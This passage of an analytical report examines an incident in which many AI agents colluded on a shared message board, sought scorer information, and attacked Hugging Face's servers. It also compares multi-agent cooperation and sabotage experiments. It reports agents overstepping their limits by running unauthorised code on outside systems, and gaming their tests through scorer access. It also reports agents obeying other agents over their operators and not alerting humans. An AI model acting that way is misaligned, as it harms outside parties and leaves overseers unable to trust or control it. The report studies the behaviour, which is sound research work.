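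The behaviour in that sentence is collaboration through improvised channels. OpenAI does not say that multi-agent training taught agents to give up their own score. OpenAI also states this as a belief, and the published evidence for it is indirect. Over one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This does not show which part of the training caused the increase. The internal model had also trained while agents were already using an earlier message board, so it could have learned the behaviour there.

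To predict κ, we would also need to know how OpenAI divided the reward among the agents. As in step four, κ was 1 in training if the agents shared the sum of their scores, and 0 if each received only its own score.

A third possibility is that OpenAI rewarded subagents according to the lead agent's result. A subagent that submits no answer of its own has no score to sacrifice, so this training would never give it the choice agents faced in July. It could still teach subagents to do whatever other agents assign them. OpenAI has not published which of these methods it used, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

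### Why agents joined in

Shared goals explain most of the cooperation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
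| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. If the classifications are roughly right, nearly every agent wanted something that could help it with its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Agents with κ = 0 could have joined to get help with their own tasks.

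More surprisingly, the investigators noticed no free-riding. Agents preferred work that would also help with their own task, and a few concentrated on that task, but none seemed to leave the general research to others. Explicit trades were also rare. An agent with an impossible task gave up little by helping, since it had little to gain from saving its budget. That explains part of this behavior, but not why agents built tools for tasks unlike their own or passed on what they knew just before their runs ended.

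### Why some risked their own score

Shared goals cannot explain why an agent would run an experiment whose result arrives after the agent is gone. One agent noted that it would not see the evidence itself and called the act altruistic. Such an act is easier when the agent gives up little, but the agent must still have had some other reason to do it. The main candidates are a learned concern for the group's total payoff, obedience to other agents, and a general willingness to help.

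The clearest evidence that the risk to an agent's own task mattered comes from an agent called 49903. It had proposed a type of experiment that would send information about the scorer to the board after an agent submitted its answer, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. Agent 49903 prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission but removed it minutes before submitting. It already expected its answer to pass, and it estimated that the extra method would help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk to its own task might be more than 20%.

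An agent with κ = 1 would probably have gone ahead. If the experiment had raised the chance of passing by 5 percentage points for each of 500 others, the expected gain would have been 25 passes, against a loss of 0.2. Then 49903 should have withdrawn only if κ was below 0.008. But the 5% may have been its estimate of how much the method would help its own task, and the others may have had much less to gain. In that case, we can't infer an upper limit on κ from its reasoning, only that it put its own score first.

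Other agents went further when they thought their score was already lost. One still had a very large budget and worried that an experiment would forfeit its chance. After others urged it on, it decided that its expected score might already be close to zero and that a sacrifice was rational. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how the experiment went.

An agent called KAM1196A gave almost every possible reason at different times. It first promised to run an experiment because it thought it should obey the collective, then tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to many others favoured going ahead. It apparently did so, although the investigators are not certain. An agent trained on the group's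 total might weigh the value to others this way, but so might one looking for a reason to comply.

Good evidence also supports obedience as an explanation. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and continued. Wijk and colleagues also think that agents may have taken requests on the board for instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the main coordinator.

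But agents did not simply obey. The first agents volunteered for 49903's idea before the coordinator appointed any recruiters. Some agents ignored requests to pause, some vetoed others' plans, and some refused to take part in the attack. After the first wave of experiments, however, interest faded until the coordinator assigned agents to revive it. Instructions therefore seem to have mattered more for keeping the experiments going than for starting them.

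General helpfulness, like that of Claude Fable 5.1 in Perrault and Wilder's experiment, would explain why agents helped peers with unrelated tasks. However, their helpfulness rarely extended to outsiders. The attack harmed Hugging Face, and ethical doubts seldom stopped an agent for long. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting outside the group, and none in which it did so. The agents were colluding by the definition at the start of this report.

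Group reward would explain that boundary, since a reward based on the team's scores excludes outsiders. It would also explain why agents counted how many others an experiment would help. But agents might ignore outsiders simply because their training rewards never depend on them, whether or not teammates share a reward. The reluctance of 49903 and KAM1196A also suggests that the agents gave their own score much more weight than anyone else's. Group reward remains a plausible cause, but the public evidence would also be explained if agents gave others' scores a little weight, expected to lose very little by helping and deferred somewhat to instructions.

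These explanations make different predictions about a new experiment in which volunteering may end an agent's run:

| Explanation | If no other agent asks | If the agent expects to pass its own task | If only outsiders benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward | Still volunteers | Volunteers if the group's total rises | Stops |
| Obedience | Stops | Still volunteers if told to | Still volunteers if told to |
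| Shared goals | Does not volunteer | Does not volunteer | Does not volunteer |
| General helpfulness | Still volunteers | Volunteers less | Still volunteers |

The incident cannot separate the effects of all these conditions because they changed together. Recruiters deliberately approached agents with little to lose, so those agents were often also under the most pressure. A developer could vary each condition separately in a closed simulation. The developer could also train one version of a model on individual rewards and another on shared rewards, then compare how often each volunteers.

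### Copies that did not cooperate

People who favour the group-reward explanation have pointed to weaker cooperation among Anthropic's models. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), copies of a model given conflicting goals behaved very differently from the agents on the message board. The researchers told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

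This is close to the test that Perrault and Wilder suggested for telling whether an agent cares about its group or only shares its goal. Only one copy could finish its assignment, so identical weights did not give the copies a common interest. If each had cared as much about the others' success as its own, it would have had little reason to fight over which one succeeded. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, copies settled on the same strategy, as Hofstadter expected of players who reason alike, but they all defected at the same time instead of cooperating.

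Copies of Claude did cooperate when their goals were compatible. Forty-five copies of Mythos Preview with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Copies that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were outside the code that the separate copies were told to search. Within that code, the two methods did about equally well per token. The group also built its own tools and learned to specialise. In another experiment, three to eight sellers matched each other's prices to the penny even without a private channel.

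Building a computer game together was harder. Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, and only copies of Sonnet 5 both shared a lot of code and got most of their changes accepted. But writing interlocking code requires more coordination than posting a finding. Even so, the OpenAI agents sometimes overwrote each other's work.

The contrast between the two companies is weak evidence about training because the models, tasks, group sizes and goals all differed. In July, one solution would have helped every agent with an impossible task, while in Anthropic's sabotage experiment one copy's success meant failure for the others. Anthropic's results show that identical weights are not enough for cooperation, but they don't show that OpenAI's models had learned to value each other's scores. A fairer comparison would give Claude agents impossible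 tasks and a shared board, and give OpenAI's agents the three conflicting assignments.

### Did participation pass a threshold?

Most of the board's growth, from one agent to about 1,200 in five days, can be explained by OpenAI launching more agents rather than by the group crossing a helping threshold. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours the total was only 76, so growth had already slowed. Many more agents arrived after OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. If each new agent had the same chance of finding the board and joining in, the total would have risen in much the same way without any threshold.

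Most agents never took part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that did were at most 6% of them. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to participate, which suggests that the number of participants depended partly on how long agents had to find the board.

The board's beginning also does not look like that of a group stuck at zero contribution. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on July 6. After the tests resumed, agents started one new board on July 8 and another about five hours later. The first message on the larger board was a request for help, which could benefit its author even if nobody else had contributed yet. A group does not need to cross a threshold if the first contribution already benefits its author. However, the agents' habit of using boards may have come from training, so the new boards may not have been entirely fresh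 starts.

The attack is a better candidate. On July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. New launches cannot explain that, because these agents were already there.

But the rise came just after one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server and another confirmed it, which made the attack look much more likely to produce something useful. Even selfish agents that ignored how many others were taking part might have joined at that point. Participation would then have jumped because the payoff changed, without any bistability. Some agents probably did respond to how many others were taking part. One wrote that the attack was outside its task, but that "peers" were doing it and it should continue. Such conformity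 can create a tipping point even when κ is 0.

Bistability would also have kept participation high for a while after the attack became less promising. The incident does not clearly test this. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because of some outside process, so the drop in activity does not show how many would have chosen to leave.

The existing records could narrow the possibilities. For each agent, investigators would need to know when it started, found the board and joined the attack, and what share of the other agents were taking part when it decided. They could then compare agents from the same batch that had similar tasks and budgets and had read the same news. If participation grew because more agents were launched, an agent's chance of joining after it finds the board should not depend on how many others have joined. If there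 is a threshold, that chance should be low below some level of participation and much higher above it. Wijk and colleagues have estimated when agents took each action, usually to within a minute, so part of this analysis should be possible.

Even so, all the agents read one board, so the incident is a single observation of a group. A proper test, like the one described earlier for the guide, needs many separate boards in a closed simulation, with the same news and tasks but different numbers of scripted contributors at the start. Repeating it with agents that expect to pass their own tasks would show whether any tipping point moves with the cost term in Hamilton's rule. OpenAI has closed off access to the internal model, but outside researchers could run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol.
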